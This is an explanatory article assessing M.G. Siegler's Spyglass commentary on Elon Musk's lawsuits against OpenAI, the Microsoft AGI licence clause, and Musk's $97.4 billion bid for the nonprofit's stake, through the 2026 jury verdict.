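# M.G. Siegler on Elon Musk's Feud and Lawsuit Against OpenAI

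## Who M.G. Siegler is and what Musk and OpenAI are fighting over

M.G. Siegler is an American technology writer and investor who publishes Spyglass, a website and newsletter. Since early 2024 he has commented there on the fight between Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Musk helped found OpenAI as a charity in 2015 and left in 2018. He has since sued it twice, tried to buy control of it and built a competitor, xAI. In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland, California, found that he had filed his second lawsuit too late. Siegler has no role in the case, but he knows the industry well.

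### Siegler and Spyglass

Siegler is from Ohio, graduated from the University of Michigan in 2004, and worked on film sets in Los Angeles and then as a web developer in San Diego. According to a 2026 copy of his Wikipedia entry, *M. G. Siegler*, he blogged for the technology site VentureBeat from 2007 to 2009 and for TechCrunch, a news site about startups, from 2009 to 2014. He was also an investor for the later part of that time. Primack (2011), in *Q&A with MG Siegler*, reported that he was joining CrunchFund, the venture capital firm of his former TechCrunch boss Mike Arrington. About a year and a half later he moved to Google Ventures as a general partner, as 9to5Google reported at the time. He stayed at the firm, now called GV, until 2024. GV's *M.G. Siegler* lists Slack and Stripe among his investments there.

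Readers should know about Siegler's connection to GV, Google's venture arm. Google sells AI models in competition with both OpenAI and xAI, and it has put billions of dollars into Anthropic, another OpenAI rival, as Siegler discussed in *Inklings #003*. OpenAI's founders also set out partly to keep Google from reaching advanced AI first. Since Google competes with both sides, it isn't obvious which way the connection would bias him. He doesn't mention it in his post on Musk's first lawsuit or in his post on Musk's attempt to buy control. He did tell readers in his launch post, *In From the Cold*, that there are things he still cannot talk about, and he described himself as "a writer who invests, rather than an investor who writes."

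Siegler started Spyglass around January 2024, after moving from the San Francisco Bay Area to London. The site combines a blog, a column and a newsletter, and its *About* page calls it a "real-time notebook" of what he is reading and thinking about. Some of it is open to anyone, and some is only for subscribers, who pay $10 a month. By his own count in *One Year Undercover*, he published 665 posts in the first year.

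Much of Siegler's commentary is quick reaction. A typical newsletter item links to a news story and adds a paragraph of opinion, as in *Inklings #030*, from October 2026, which covered Apple, Amazon and Netflix. Going by the headings in Spyglass' *Inklings* archive, at least six issues between 27 April and 18 May 2026 carried an item on the Musk trial. These items were written within a day or so of the news. The longer posts also rely on other people's reporting. His post on the first lawsuit, *It Depends What the Meaning of the Acronym 'AGI' Is*, reproduces long passages from a New York Times story between his own paragraphs, so some of the sentences on Spyglass are not his.

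Siegler marks his uncertainty more openly than most columnists do. In *Elon Musk Shoves Another Chaos Wrench in OpenAI's Gears* (February 2025), he estimated what the nonprofit's share of OpenAI might be worth, calling one figure a "total guess" and another a "made up number." He reminds readers in both long posts that he is not a lawyer. In the first, he deferred on the legal question to a law professor quoted in the Times. In the second, he offered to "play one on the internet" and reported that ChatGPT agreed with him. That is weak support on a point of charity law, and ChatGPT is made by OpenAI, a party to the dispute.

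When the facts change, Siegler adds a dated note below the original text. The 2024 post has one update, from the day after Musk withdrew the suit. The February 2025 post has three within four days, and in the last he admitted that a new statement from Musk's side had left him unsure what the group was offering to buy. These notes make his record easier to check, because the early guess and the later correction are on the same page.

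### How a charity came to control a company

Musk, Sam Altman (now OpenAI's chief executive), Greg Brockman and several others founded OpenAI in 2015. They were concerned about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google had bought DeepMind, a research company with similar ambitions, and Musk did not trust Google or any other corporate sponsor with AGI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*.

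The founders' answer was to create a nonprofit. In a 2015 email that critics of OpenAI later reproduced in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, Altman proposed a structure in which "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit." In the same sentence he wanted the people working on it to get startup-like pay if it succeeded, so the tension between charity and private reward existed from the start. The public announcement, by contrast, promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot* quotes that line as central to the objection to what OpenAI did later.

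Musk was an important early donor to OpenAI. He had pledged $1 billion and conceded under oath that he gave roughly $38 million, according to *Musk v. Altman* (2026), a summary of Ars Technica's trial coverage in the newsletter Chaedrol's Washington Horizon. The money was a gift to a charity, though some news reports call it an investment, and donors get no shares or votes in return. A shareholder who dislikes a company's direction can sell or vote against the directors, but Musk had to argue that his gift came with conditions.

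Researchers were finding that AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data, and OpenAI's donors were not giving enough to pay for computing power on that scale. Altman wanted a company that could take investors' money. According to the AI podcast Limitless, Musk left in 2018 after failing to get the control he had asked for, and OpenAI set up its for-profit arm a year later.

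Microsoft became OpenAI's most important backer, though its managers at first needed persuading. In *Inklings #009*, Siegler discussed a Wired report on internal Microsoft emails from about 18 months before the company's first very large investment. Nearly all of the executive team doubted OpenAI's prospects, and they worried that it would defect to Amazon and criticize Microsoft as it left. Siegler read this as "cynical business dealings", though he allowed that few people could have foreseen where AI was heading. The investment has since earned Microsoft billions, at least on paper, but it has also made the company a defendant alongside OpenAI in Musk's lawsuit.

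A nonprofit can control a company because the right to control a company can be separated from the right to its profits. The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., has no owners. It has a board of directors with a duty to its stated purpose. If the board strays from that purpose, the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its offices, can step in. Beneath the nonprofit was a chain of companies, at least five of which Musk's lawyers named as defendants in the federal complaint, *Musk v. Altman*. Investors put their money into these companies. Until the 2025 restructuring, they received a right to a share of future profits, up to a cap, instead of ordinary voting shares. Anything above the caps was due to the nonprofit. In February 2025, Siegler described the board as "the only entity that controls the company."

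The board used that power in November 2023 to fire Altman. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him soon lost their seats. So the board had legal control, but it was hard to use against a chief executive whom staff and investors wanted to keep.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of its for-profit arm ("the conversion"). In exchange, the nonprofit would have received tens of billions of dollars to spend on charitable work. A charity's assets have to keep serving its purpose, so a charity that sells its hospital to a commercial chain, for example, must get a fair price and use the money for charity. Otherwise the chain's owners would profit from assets meant to benefit the public. OpenAI's nonprofit owned two unusual assets, its control of the company and its claim on profits above the caps, and Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk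 Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* explains that OpenAI had to compensate it for the fair market value of whatever it gave up. Neither asset had a market price, so their value was very much open to dispute.

### The two accounts

Musk says he gave money to OpenAI on the assurance that it would stay a charity, and that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" by turning it into a business that made them rich. He testified that he had not opposed a small for-profit that funded the nonprofit, "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog." He told the jury that a win for OpenAI would destroy the foundation of charitable giving in America.

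OpenAI says that Musk accepted the need for a for-profit, wanted to control it, and left when the other founders refused. It says he sued only once OpenAI was making "meaningful progress" without him, a phrase from its first public reply, as reported in *OpenAI pushes back on Musk after lawsuit* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024). It also says he continued because his own AI company could not beat OpenAI in the market. On a web page about the dispute, OpenAI attributes his conduct to "jealousy, regret for walking away from OpenAI" and a desire to derail a competitor.

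These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Musk concedes that some kind of for-profit was acceptable, and OpenAI does not deny that he gave the money. Much of OpenAI's version concerns Musk's motives, but a jealous competitor can still have a valid claim. Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, made roughly this point in Tech Brew's *Why Elon Musk sued OpenAI (Musk's version)* (2026). He said that whether Musk cares about the nonprofit may not matter legally, but evidence that he backed a for-profit arm could weaken his claim that OpenAI broke a charitable trust, which is a duty to use donated assets for their intended purpose. A harder question is whether the founders' 2015 statements bound anyone. The jury did not reach it, because they stopped at the first question on the verdict form, which was about timing, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached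 Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). There is therefore no verdict on who was right about the charity.

### Main events, 2015 to 2026

- **2015:** Altman, Musk, Brockman and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- **2018:** Musk leaves.
- **2019:** OpenAI creates the for-profit arm, and Microsoft makes its first large investment.
- **September 2020:** Microsoft obtains an exclusive licence to OpenAI technology that falls short of AGI.
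- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **July 2023:** Musk announces xAI.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board fires Altman, who returns within days.
- **February 2024:** Musk files *Musk v. Altman* (2024) in a San Francisco court (the state suit).
- **June 2024:** Musk withdraws the state suit.
- **August 2024:** Musk sues again, in federal court (the federal suit).
- **November 2024:** Musk asks a judge to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company.
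- **December 2024:** OpenAI announces the conversion.
- **January 2025:** Musk asks two state attorneys general to auction a stake in OpenAI, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.
- **10 February 2025:** A group led by Musk offers $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI (the bid).
- **14 February 2025:** OpenAI's board rejects the bid.
- **5 May 2025:** OpenAI drops the conversion; the for-profit arm is to become a public benefit corporation, a company legally bound to weigh a public purpose alongside profit.
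- **October 2025:** OpenAI completes its restructuring, and the nonprofit takes the name OpenAI Foundation.
- **27 April 2026:** The federal suit goes to trial in Oakland.
- **18 May 2026:** The jury finds that Musk sued too late, and the judge dismisses his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

### Where Siegler stands

Siegler has doubted Musk's motives from the beginning. He called the first complaint "sour grapes" and the bid a "very Muskian attempt" to delay OpenAI and cause chaos, but he thought Musk had found real weak points. He called Musk's case about who gets to declare that OpenAI has built AGI "not the worst argument", since OpenAI and Microsoft both stood to lose money from an honest answer, though he trusted Musk no more than them to give one. He also expected the board to have more trouble rejecting the bid than Altman's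 mocking reply on social media implied.

He had less patience for the trial. In *Inklings #011*, three days before the verdict, he wondered whether the case would get past the filing deadline and expected little from it "beyond embarrassment for pretty much all involved." After the jury threw the case out for missing that deadline, he called it "a colossal waste of time" in *Inklings #012*.

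## The 2024 lawsuit and the question of who decides what counts as AGI

Musk filed the state suit on 29 February 2024. He claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had broken a "Founding Agreement" with him, under which OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly unless safety required otherwise. In his *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), he asked a San Francisco court to make OpenAI publish its research again and to stop it using the nonprofit's assets to enrich Microsoft or anyone else. He also asked the court to rule that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was AGI.

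In *It Depends What the Meaning of the Acronym 'AGI' Is*, Siegler wrote that the news at first seemed "almost a throwaway" because it was no surprise that Musk was suing OpenAI. He then decided that it might be "the most important lawsuit in quite some time in Silicon Valley" because of the request about GPT-4. He found it "wild" that, if the case went to trial, jurors who probably knew little about the technology would have to define AGI.

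### The argument about GPT-4

Siegler thought that Musk had cleverly turned OpenAI's own contract with Microsoft against it. As he follows it, the argument runs:

1. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excludes AGI.
2. GPT-4 is AGI, going by what Microsoft's own researchers wrote about it.
3. So the licence does not cover GPT-4.
4. OpenAI's board can't be trusted to say so, because both companies would lose money if it did.

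OpenAI had said publicly that the licence excluded AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement from 2019, when Microsoft first invested, that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Musk didn't attach the contract to his complaint. He relied on OpenAI's website, which also said that the board "determines when we've attained AGI." If the contract excluded only what the board had declared to be AGI, Microsoft kept its rights to GPT-4 until the board made that declaration, however capable the model was. Musk therefore had to persuade the court to overrule the board or decide in its place. Siegler doesn't discuss this problem, although a New York Times passage in his post mentions the board's role.

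The evidence that GPT-4 was AGI was weak. Musk cited its exam results, including a score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and 77% on a test for sommeliers. He also cited *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. The word "incomplete" weakens his case, since an incomplete AGI is arguably not yet an AGI. The researchers' paper also did not commit Microsoft to any interpretation of its contract with OpenAI.

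Whether GPT-4 counts as AGI depends on the definition. Musk described AGI as a machine "having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human", and GPT-4 arguably fit that description. OpenAI's own definition is stricter. It requires a system to beat humans at *most* economically valuable work, and exam scores don't show that a model can do that. OpenAI's *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024) denied that GPT-4 met even Musk's definition. Siegler also doubted that it did, and presumed that nobody really thought GPT-4 was "a fully intelligent system". But he added that no one had a concrete definition of AGI, so Musk's lawyers could argue for a loose one.

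It later emerged that the two companies had a concrete but odd definition. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site, on an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under it, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. That is more than the value of the entire for-profit arm, which Musk's complaint put at nearly $80 billion. GPT-4 would have fallen far short of this definition. However, Musk's claim was about the September 2020 licence, and it isn't clear whether the 2023 definition applied to it.

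Musk's argument about the board was stronger. After the upheaval of November 2023, he argued, OpenAI had a "captured, conflicted, and compliant" board with every reason to delay declaring that the company had reached AGI, so that AGI would always be a day away, like "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*. Microsoft had an observer on the board, had paid only a fraction of a promised $10 billion, and ran the cloud computers that OpenAI relied on.

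Microsoft clearly had an interest in delaying a declaration of AGI, but OpenAI's incentives were more mixed than Musk allowed. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, a news article about the companies' 2025 deal, argues instead that OpenAI had an obvious reason to declare AGI as soon as possible, because it would regain control of its own technology. Siegler later wrote, in *Microsoft Claws Away 'The Clause' as OpenAI Claws Back Some Independence* (April 2026), that the clause had given OpenAI "a position of power over Microsoft." But in early 2024 OpenAI badly needed Microsoft's money and computers, so Musk's account was probably closer to the truth then. The board's conflict of interest is a good reason to let someone else decide what counts as AGI, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 qualified, since even a badly conflicted board can be right that a model isn't AGI.

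### Sour grapes and a fair point

Siegler thought the suit was sour grapes but still took its conflict-of-interest argument seriously. Many others saw only sour grapes. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI who also had money at stake, summed up the suit as "If you can't innovate, litigate", as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Sam Altman's OpenAI comes out swinging against 'incoherent' and 'frivolous' Elon Musk*.

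Siegler was right to separate Musk's motives from the questions his lawsuit raised. A court could check the terms of the licence, the abilities of GPT-4 and the makeup of the board without trusting Musk. The evidence on these points would have been the same if a donor with no rival company and no grudge had filed the complaint.

Musk's motive does matter to his credibility where the only evidence is his word, for example about what Altman promised him in conversation. It also matters to what a court should let him have. OpenAI's lawyers warned that he would use discovery to get at its proprietary records and technology, and that the orders he wanted would benefit a competitor. That worry seems reasonable, but it doesn't answer his claim about the licence, and a judge could deal with it by limiting what Musk's side could see.

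Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, also took the complaint seriously. In *Breaking news* (2024), he called Musk's account of the facts largely accurate and wrote that "Elon has a point." He was persuaded mainly by the charge that OpenAI had drifted from its original mission. That charge is simpler than the one about GPT-4, and I think it is stronger. Marcus declined to predict who would win, because the outcome depended on the legal theory.

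### Who should decide, and who could sue

Siegler also didn't trust Musk to decide what counts as AGI, and xAI stood to gain from any order that made OpenAI's research public. Having ruled out OpenAI, Microsoft and Musk, Siegler was left with the jury to decide.

The jury would have needed to decide only what OpenAI and Microsoft meant by "AGI" in their contract, not what AGI is in general. Courts interpret contract terms all the time, so the task might have been less strange than Siegler feared. A judge might have decided the question instead, since Musk asked for a "judicial determination."

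On 27 March 2024, OpenAI asked the judge to strike out Musk's requests for rulings on AGI, as Joe Dworetzky, a former litigator, reported for Local News Matters. Its lawyers concentrated on Q*, a rumoured OpenAI project that Musk wanted the court to declare AGI along with GPT-4. They said that Musk didn't know what Q* was, and that courts should not speculate about unfinished technology. Musk replied that if a court could not review a system still in development, OpenAI's systems would always be in development. OpenAI's objection was sensible for Q*, which nobody outside the company had seen, but much weaker for GPT-4, which OpenAI had been selling for a year.

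A more basic problem was whether Musk could bring the case. Siegler quoted the Times story, in which Brian Quinn, a law professor at Boston College, thought that Musk had made a compelling case that OpenAI had abandoned its roots, but that he lacked standing. Nonprofit law generally leaves such challenges to a charity's dues-paying members, its directors and state regulators. Musk was no longer a director, and he could not have been a member because the certificate of incorporation attached to his complaint provides that OpenAI, Inc. "shall not have any members."

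Siegler joked, "If only there were some former, pissed-off ex-directors of OpenAI out there..." He presumably meant the directors who lost their seats after firing Altman, including the researcher Helen Toner. The joke doesn't quite work legally, because Quinn was talking about a charity's own directors and these people had left the board.

Musk tried to get around the problem by suing over a contract, since a person can sue over a broken promise made to them regardless of who has the right to police the charity. His case therefore depended heavily on the Founding Agreement, which is why OpenAI's lawyers called it "a fiction." Musk had no single signed document, so he pieced the agreement together from emails and the certificate of incorporation. The certificate says that OpenAI will "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable," and the words "when applicable" give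 OpenAI a lot of discretion over what to open source.

Quinn turned out to be partly right. The judge in the federal suit ruled that Musk could not sue on the nonprofit's behalf, as OpenAI (2026) noted in a pretrial court filing, but she let him try to enforce conditions he said he had attached to his own gifts.

### The withdrawal

Musk dropped the state suit on 11 June 2024. His lawyers gave no reason, and a judge was due to hear OpenAI's request for dismissal the next day, according to Malay Mail's *Elon Musk withdraws lawsuit against OpenAI* (2024). In an update to his post, Siegler pointed to the timing and wrote that many legal experts suspected the judge might well have thrown the case out "given the (lack of) evidence."

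The timing does suggest that Musk's lawyers were worried, but Siegler's explanation isn't quite right. OpenAI had filed a demurrer, arguing that Musk would have no valid claim even if the facts in his complaint were true. A judge doesn't weigh evidence at that stage, so the risk for Musk was that his complaint failed to describe a contract, whatever evidence he might have found later.

Siegler named none of the experts, and other observers expected Musk's suit to survive the request to dismiss it. Dworetzky thought a complete dismissal unlikely, since a demurrer is a fairly low bar for a plaintiff to clear and judges often let plaintiffs rewrite a weak complaint. A lawyer interviewed by Gazetteer SF also thought Musk would probably defeat the request. Musk withdrew the suit "without prejudice", which meant he could file it again, as Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against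 OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2024) explained. He filed the federal suit less than two months later.

### What became of the AGI clause

No jury defined AGI. The four claims against OpenAI remaining for the 2026 trial concerned fraud, unjust enrichment and charitable trust. The judge told jurors that "this isn't a technical case", and AGI "eluded direct discussion" in the courtroom, as The Information reported on the day of closing arguments.

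OpenAI and Microsoft dealt with the clause themselves, in two steps. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) announced the first on 28 October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods.

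The panel partly met the objection Siegler had found persuasive in 2024. In *OpenAI Gets Their Cake and Microsoft Gets Their Stake*, he called the board's old power to declare AGI "a huge conflict of interest" and welcomed the better structure. He also asked who would sit on the panel and how they could define something the rest of the world couldn't. Musk's lawsuit may have drawn attention to the problem, but the change came from a negotiation in which Microsoft was protecting its own access.

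The second step came on 27 April 2026, the day the federal trial opened. Two months earlier, OpenAI (2026) had said in a joint statement with Microsoft that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a cap. The announcement does not mention AGI, so the end of the AGI clause is an inference from these terms. Willison and Siegler both drew that inference the same day, and Siegler wrote that a date had replaced the clause. He wondered whether the AGI question might still come up at the trial.

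Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, confirmed the inference in September, when reporters asked him whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI as it released a new model, GPT-6 Astra. He said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept," remarks that Siegler (2026) quotes from the technology site The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Brockman also said "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified.

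Siegler concluded that AGI had become a "marketing" term. He found it "a bit disappointing" that OpenAI was so flippant about a word it had itself given so much meaning, partly through the clause.

The order of events fits Musk's *Annie* argument fairly well. Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed the AGI era about four months after doing so stopped affecting Microsoft's rights. But Astra came three and a half years after GPT-4 and was far more capable, so OpenAI had an honest reason to change its answer. Brockman's suggestion that Astra might mark the arrival of AGI also doesn't support Musk's claim that GPT-4 was already AGI.

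## The $97.4 billion bid and the price of the nonprofit's stake

In early January 2025, soon after OpenAI announced the conversion, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. He told them he assumed they would arrange "competitive bidding" to find the fair market value of the nonprofit's assets, according to the Associated Press' *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion* (2025). Siegler wrote, "Also fun: this would presumably allow Musk himself to bid on the stake!"

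A month later Musk bid, although as far as Siegler knew, neither state had responded to the idea of an auction. In *Elon Musk Shoves Another Chaos Wrench in OpenAI's Gears*, Siegler wrote that he had "more or less predicted it." That is fair, except that he had expected Musk to wait for an auction. He now thought Musk was trying to force the states to act.

### A bid that did not have to succeed

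On 10 February 2025, Toberoff sent OpenAI's board a letter offering $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets. He said the bidders would match or exceed any higher bid. They included xAI, several investment firms with ties to Musk, such as Baron Capital and Valor, and a firm belonging to Ari Emanuel, the chief executive of the entertainment company Endeavor. OpenAI (2025) listed them in counterclaims it filed against Musk and xAI that April, and noted that others remained unidentified.

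Siegler subtitled his post "Can he even buy a non-profit? Does it matter?" and thought it might not matter. A charity that meant to stay as it was could have told Musk it was not for sale, but OpenAI's board was planning the conversion and had to get a fair price. After a $97.4 billion offer, the board would have to explain why it was accepting less. Siegler therefore read the bid as an attempt to "set a floor" for the nonprofit's value.

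Siegler wrote that if the price for the nonprofit went up, either OpenAI would have to be worth more or the other would-be shareholders would have to accept smaller stakes. The next day he added that even if Musk failed to derail the conversion, the bid would probably slow it and could make it more expensive for everyone involved.

Garrison Lovely, the journalist behind Obsolete, reached almost the same conclusion as soon as news of the bid broke, describing it as a wrench thrown into the restructuring and an attempt to put a floor on the price. He expected Altman to get the restructuring done anyway, but worried about the cost, because OpenAI could not offer future investors any equity it gave to the nonprofit.

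### Siegler's arithmetic

Some readers wondered why OpenAI would even consider $97.4 billion when investors had valued it at $157 billion and were discussing $300 billion. Siegler explained that Musk was bidding only for what the nonprofit owned, and the other investors had claims of their own. He guessed that the nonprofit would get 25% of the new company and worked from there:

- **Value of a 25% share at the old valuation:** 25% × $157 billion = about $39 billion.
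- **Value of a 25% share at the new valuation:** 25% × $300 billion = $75 billion.
- **Musk's premium over the second figure:** $97.4 billion − $75 billion = $22.4 billion.
- **Share that the bid implied at the new valuation:** $97.4 billion ÷ $300 billion = about 32.5%.
- **Share that the bid implied at the old valuation:** $97.4 billion ÷ $157 billion = about 62%.

The arithmetic is right, and the 25% figure had more basis than Siegler suggests by calling it a "total guess". Lovely cites an October 2024 report by The Information that OpenAI planned to give the nonprofit at least 25% of the new company, a stake then worth $37.5 billion.

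However, Siegler wrongly treated the nonprofit as an ordinary shareholder. An ordinary 25% shareholder has a claim on a quarter of all profits, but the nonprofit's claim began only above the investors' caps, which for some were as high as 100 times their investment. The nonprofit might get very little if OpenAI became moderately profitable, but most of the money if it made trillions of dollars. A fixed percentage of today's valuation is therefore a poor measure of that claim. Siegler probably left this out because he didn't take the caps seriously; in May 2025 he called the whole arrangement "silly to begin with."

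He also put no price on control. Buyers usually pay extra for the right to run a company, and Lovely puts this control premium at 20–30% of a company's value typically and up to 70% in extreme cases. For a $300 billion company, that is $60 billion to $210 billion before counting any share of profits. On these figures, Musk's "floor" could have been well below a fair price. But a 30% premium on Siegler's $75 billion would be $97.5 billion, almost exactly the bid. That is probably a coincidence, but it suggests the offer was in a normal range for a takeover if 25% was the right starting point.

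Ordinary premiums may be a bad guide here. Buyers normally pay for control of a company to make more money, but the nonprofit's board was supposed to use its control to protect the public. Michael Dorff, who runs a law and policy institute at UCLA, told Lovely that if AGI was five years away, control might be worth "almost infinite amounts of money." Encode, an advocacy group that supported Musk's position in court, argued that the nonprofit should not sell control at any price. Siegler considered how much the bid would cost OpenAI but didn't discuss whether the nonprofit should sell at all.

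### Emanuel's 51%

Four days after the bid, Siegler realized he might have misunderstood what Musk's group wanted. Emanuel had said at a live recording of *Freakonomics Radio* that the group was offering the charity $97.4 billion for its majority share of the for-profit business, "call it 51%", rather than trying to buy the charity itself.

Siegler couldn't tell whether Emanuel knew something the public didn't or was "just not fully in command of the facts." He suspected that the 51% came from old reports that Microsoft controlled 49%, but OpenAI had taken money from many other investors since then. Investors also held profit rights instead of shares at the time, so it was unclear what 51% referred to. Siegler noted that if it meant 51% of the company's value, the bid valued OpenAI at just under $200 billion. That was more than the $157 billion valuation from its last funding round but much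 less than the $300 billion under discussion.

Emanuel also said that Altman and the board were offering the nonprofit only $30 billion. Siegler didn't know where this number came from. He divided it by 51% and got a valuation of "just over $60B" (it is slightly under $59 billion), but dividing by 51% was probably a mistake. Lovely's post from the day of the bid cites a late January Financial Times report that the nonprofit might receive around $30 billion. That was a possible payment for everything the nonprofit was giving up, so it has no obvious connection to Emanuel's 51%. It would have equaled a 10% stake in a $300 billion company.

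### Musk's case and OpenAI's

Musk said the bid was meant to make OpenAI "the open-source, safety-focused force for good it once was." Siegler thought this might rally people to Musk's side and carry legal weight, since OpenAI was asking to change its structure. Two days after the bid, Musk's group told the court that it would withdraw the offer if OpenAI halted the conversion and preserved the charity's mission. Siegler thought this made the intention behind the bid "pretty clear."

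It suggests that Musk cared more about stopping the conversion than about owning the assets, though a sincere defender of the charity could have made the same offer, since he would want it to keep its assets or at least get a good price for them. The bidders' identity is harder to reconcile with Musk's stated aim. Bret Taylor, the chairman of OpenAI's board, testified in 2026 that a bid by for-profit investors for a nonprofit "felt contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit" (Hairsine 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). Musk conceded at the trial that xAI had not open-sourced its latest models, according to The Mendocino Voice.

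Within hours, Altman replied "no thank you" on X, formerly Twitter, and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion, a tenth of Musk's price (Nusca, 2025). The next day he told Axios that OpenAI was not for sale and that Musk was a competitor who could not beat it in the market. The board unanimously rejected the bid on 14 February, and Taylor said that any reorganization would "strengthen our nonprofit and its mission" (Fortune, 2025). Siegler pointed out that the rejection "does not change the fact that the offer was made", so the figure could still come up when OpenAI negotiated the nonprofit's share.

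In its April counterclaims, OpenAI called the offer a "sham bid", accused Musk and xAI of unfair competition and of interfering with its business relationships, and asked for damages. It said the letter contained no evidence of financing and that none of the bidders had examined the business. It also described a CNBC interview in which Ron Baron, one of the backers, admitted to committing only $5 million. By OpenAI's account, Baron suggested the point was to get "discovery" and see "behind the wall" at the company.

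It bothered Siegler that he couldn't work out where such an exact price came from. OpenAI said the number was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in Iain Banks' science fiction novel *Look to Windward*. That claim is weakly supported, because OpenAI's source was an opinion article in the Guardian and the price in the letter, $97.375 billion, matches the character's number only after rounding.

OpenAI's counterclaims support Siegler's reading of the bid's purpose, complaining that Musk was publicly and artificially trying to raise the floor for the nonprofit's valuation. That complaint is in some tension with OpenAI's claim that the bid was a sham. An attorney general has little reason to treat an offer without financing as a market price, so the stronger OpenAI's evidence of a sham, the less the bid should have affected the valuation.

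Musk's side later gave a similar account of the bid's purpose, in friendlier terms. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, testified in 2026 that Altman was on both sides of the negotiation and was trying to discount the nonprofit's assets. He said the group bid to "create a market bid" that the attorney general would have to consider, according to a Verge report that AIChief republished. Lopatto (2026) noted in The Verge's live coverage that Birchall had just said he had no firsthand knowledge of the bid, so he is not an ideal witness. Still, both parties to the lawsuit have described the bid roughly as Siegler did on the first day.

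### The nonprofit keeps control

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all and that the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation. OpenAI said it had made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. In *OpenAI Attempts to Have Their For-Profit Cake and Eat It Too*, Siegler concluded that OpenAI had not expected to win the fight to become a full for-profit. He wrote that "many others held wrenches here too," giving Musk only part of the credit.

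Musk had bid for both the nonprofit's control and its claim on profits. After the reversal, the nonprofit was giving up only the claim on profits, which should have lowered the price OpenAI had to pay. The subtitle of Siegler's next post nevertheless referred to an "FMV floor set by Elon Musk" (FMV is fair market value), so he still saw the bid as a constraint on OpenAI.

About a week later, Siegler reviewed the situation in *Not a Normal Company*, titled after Altman's remark that OpenAI "is not a normal company and never will be." He thought OpenAI might have hoped that the reversal would get Musk "off of their backs", but Musk's lawyer had said the next day that the fight would go on. Microsoft had not approved the new structure either, and was still negotiating over its future stake and its access to OpenAI's technology.

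Siegler had also asked how the nonprofit would keep control if its stake shrank as OpenAI raised more money. OpenAI's solution was "Class N" shares, which let the nonprofit control the company's board even if it sells its entire equity stake, as Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

### Did the bid raise the price?

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reported. The nonprofit received a 26% stake, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's description of its structure, the nonprofit also received a warrant, which gives it the right to significant additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant replaces a little of the nonprofit's old claim on very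 large profits.

The nonprofit's stake ended up worth much more than the floor set by Musk's $97.4 billion bid, mainly because OpenAI's valuation had risen to about $500 billion. At the $300 billion valuation that Siegler used, a 26% stake would have been worth $78 billion, about $19 billion less than Musk offered. The 26% stake was also smaller than the 32.5% that Siegler had calculated from the bid, and very close to his original guess of 25%.

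Some evidence suggests that the nonprofit's terms improved. Microsoft disclosed that its stake would have been 32.5% without the recent funding rounds, which diluted it to about 27%. If those rounds diluted the nonprofit in the same proportion, its 26% stake would have been about 31% before them, somewhat above the 25% minimum reported in October 2024. And if the Financial Times was right about the $30 billion figure, OpenAI was considering a far worse deal for the nonprofit just before Musk bid.

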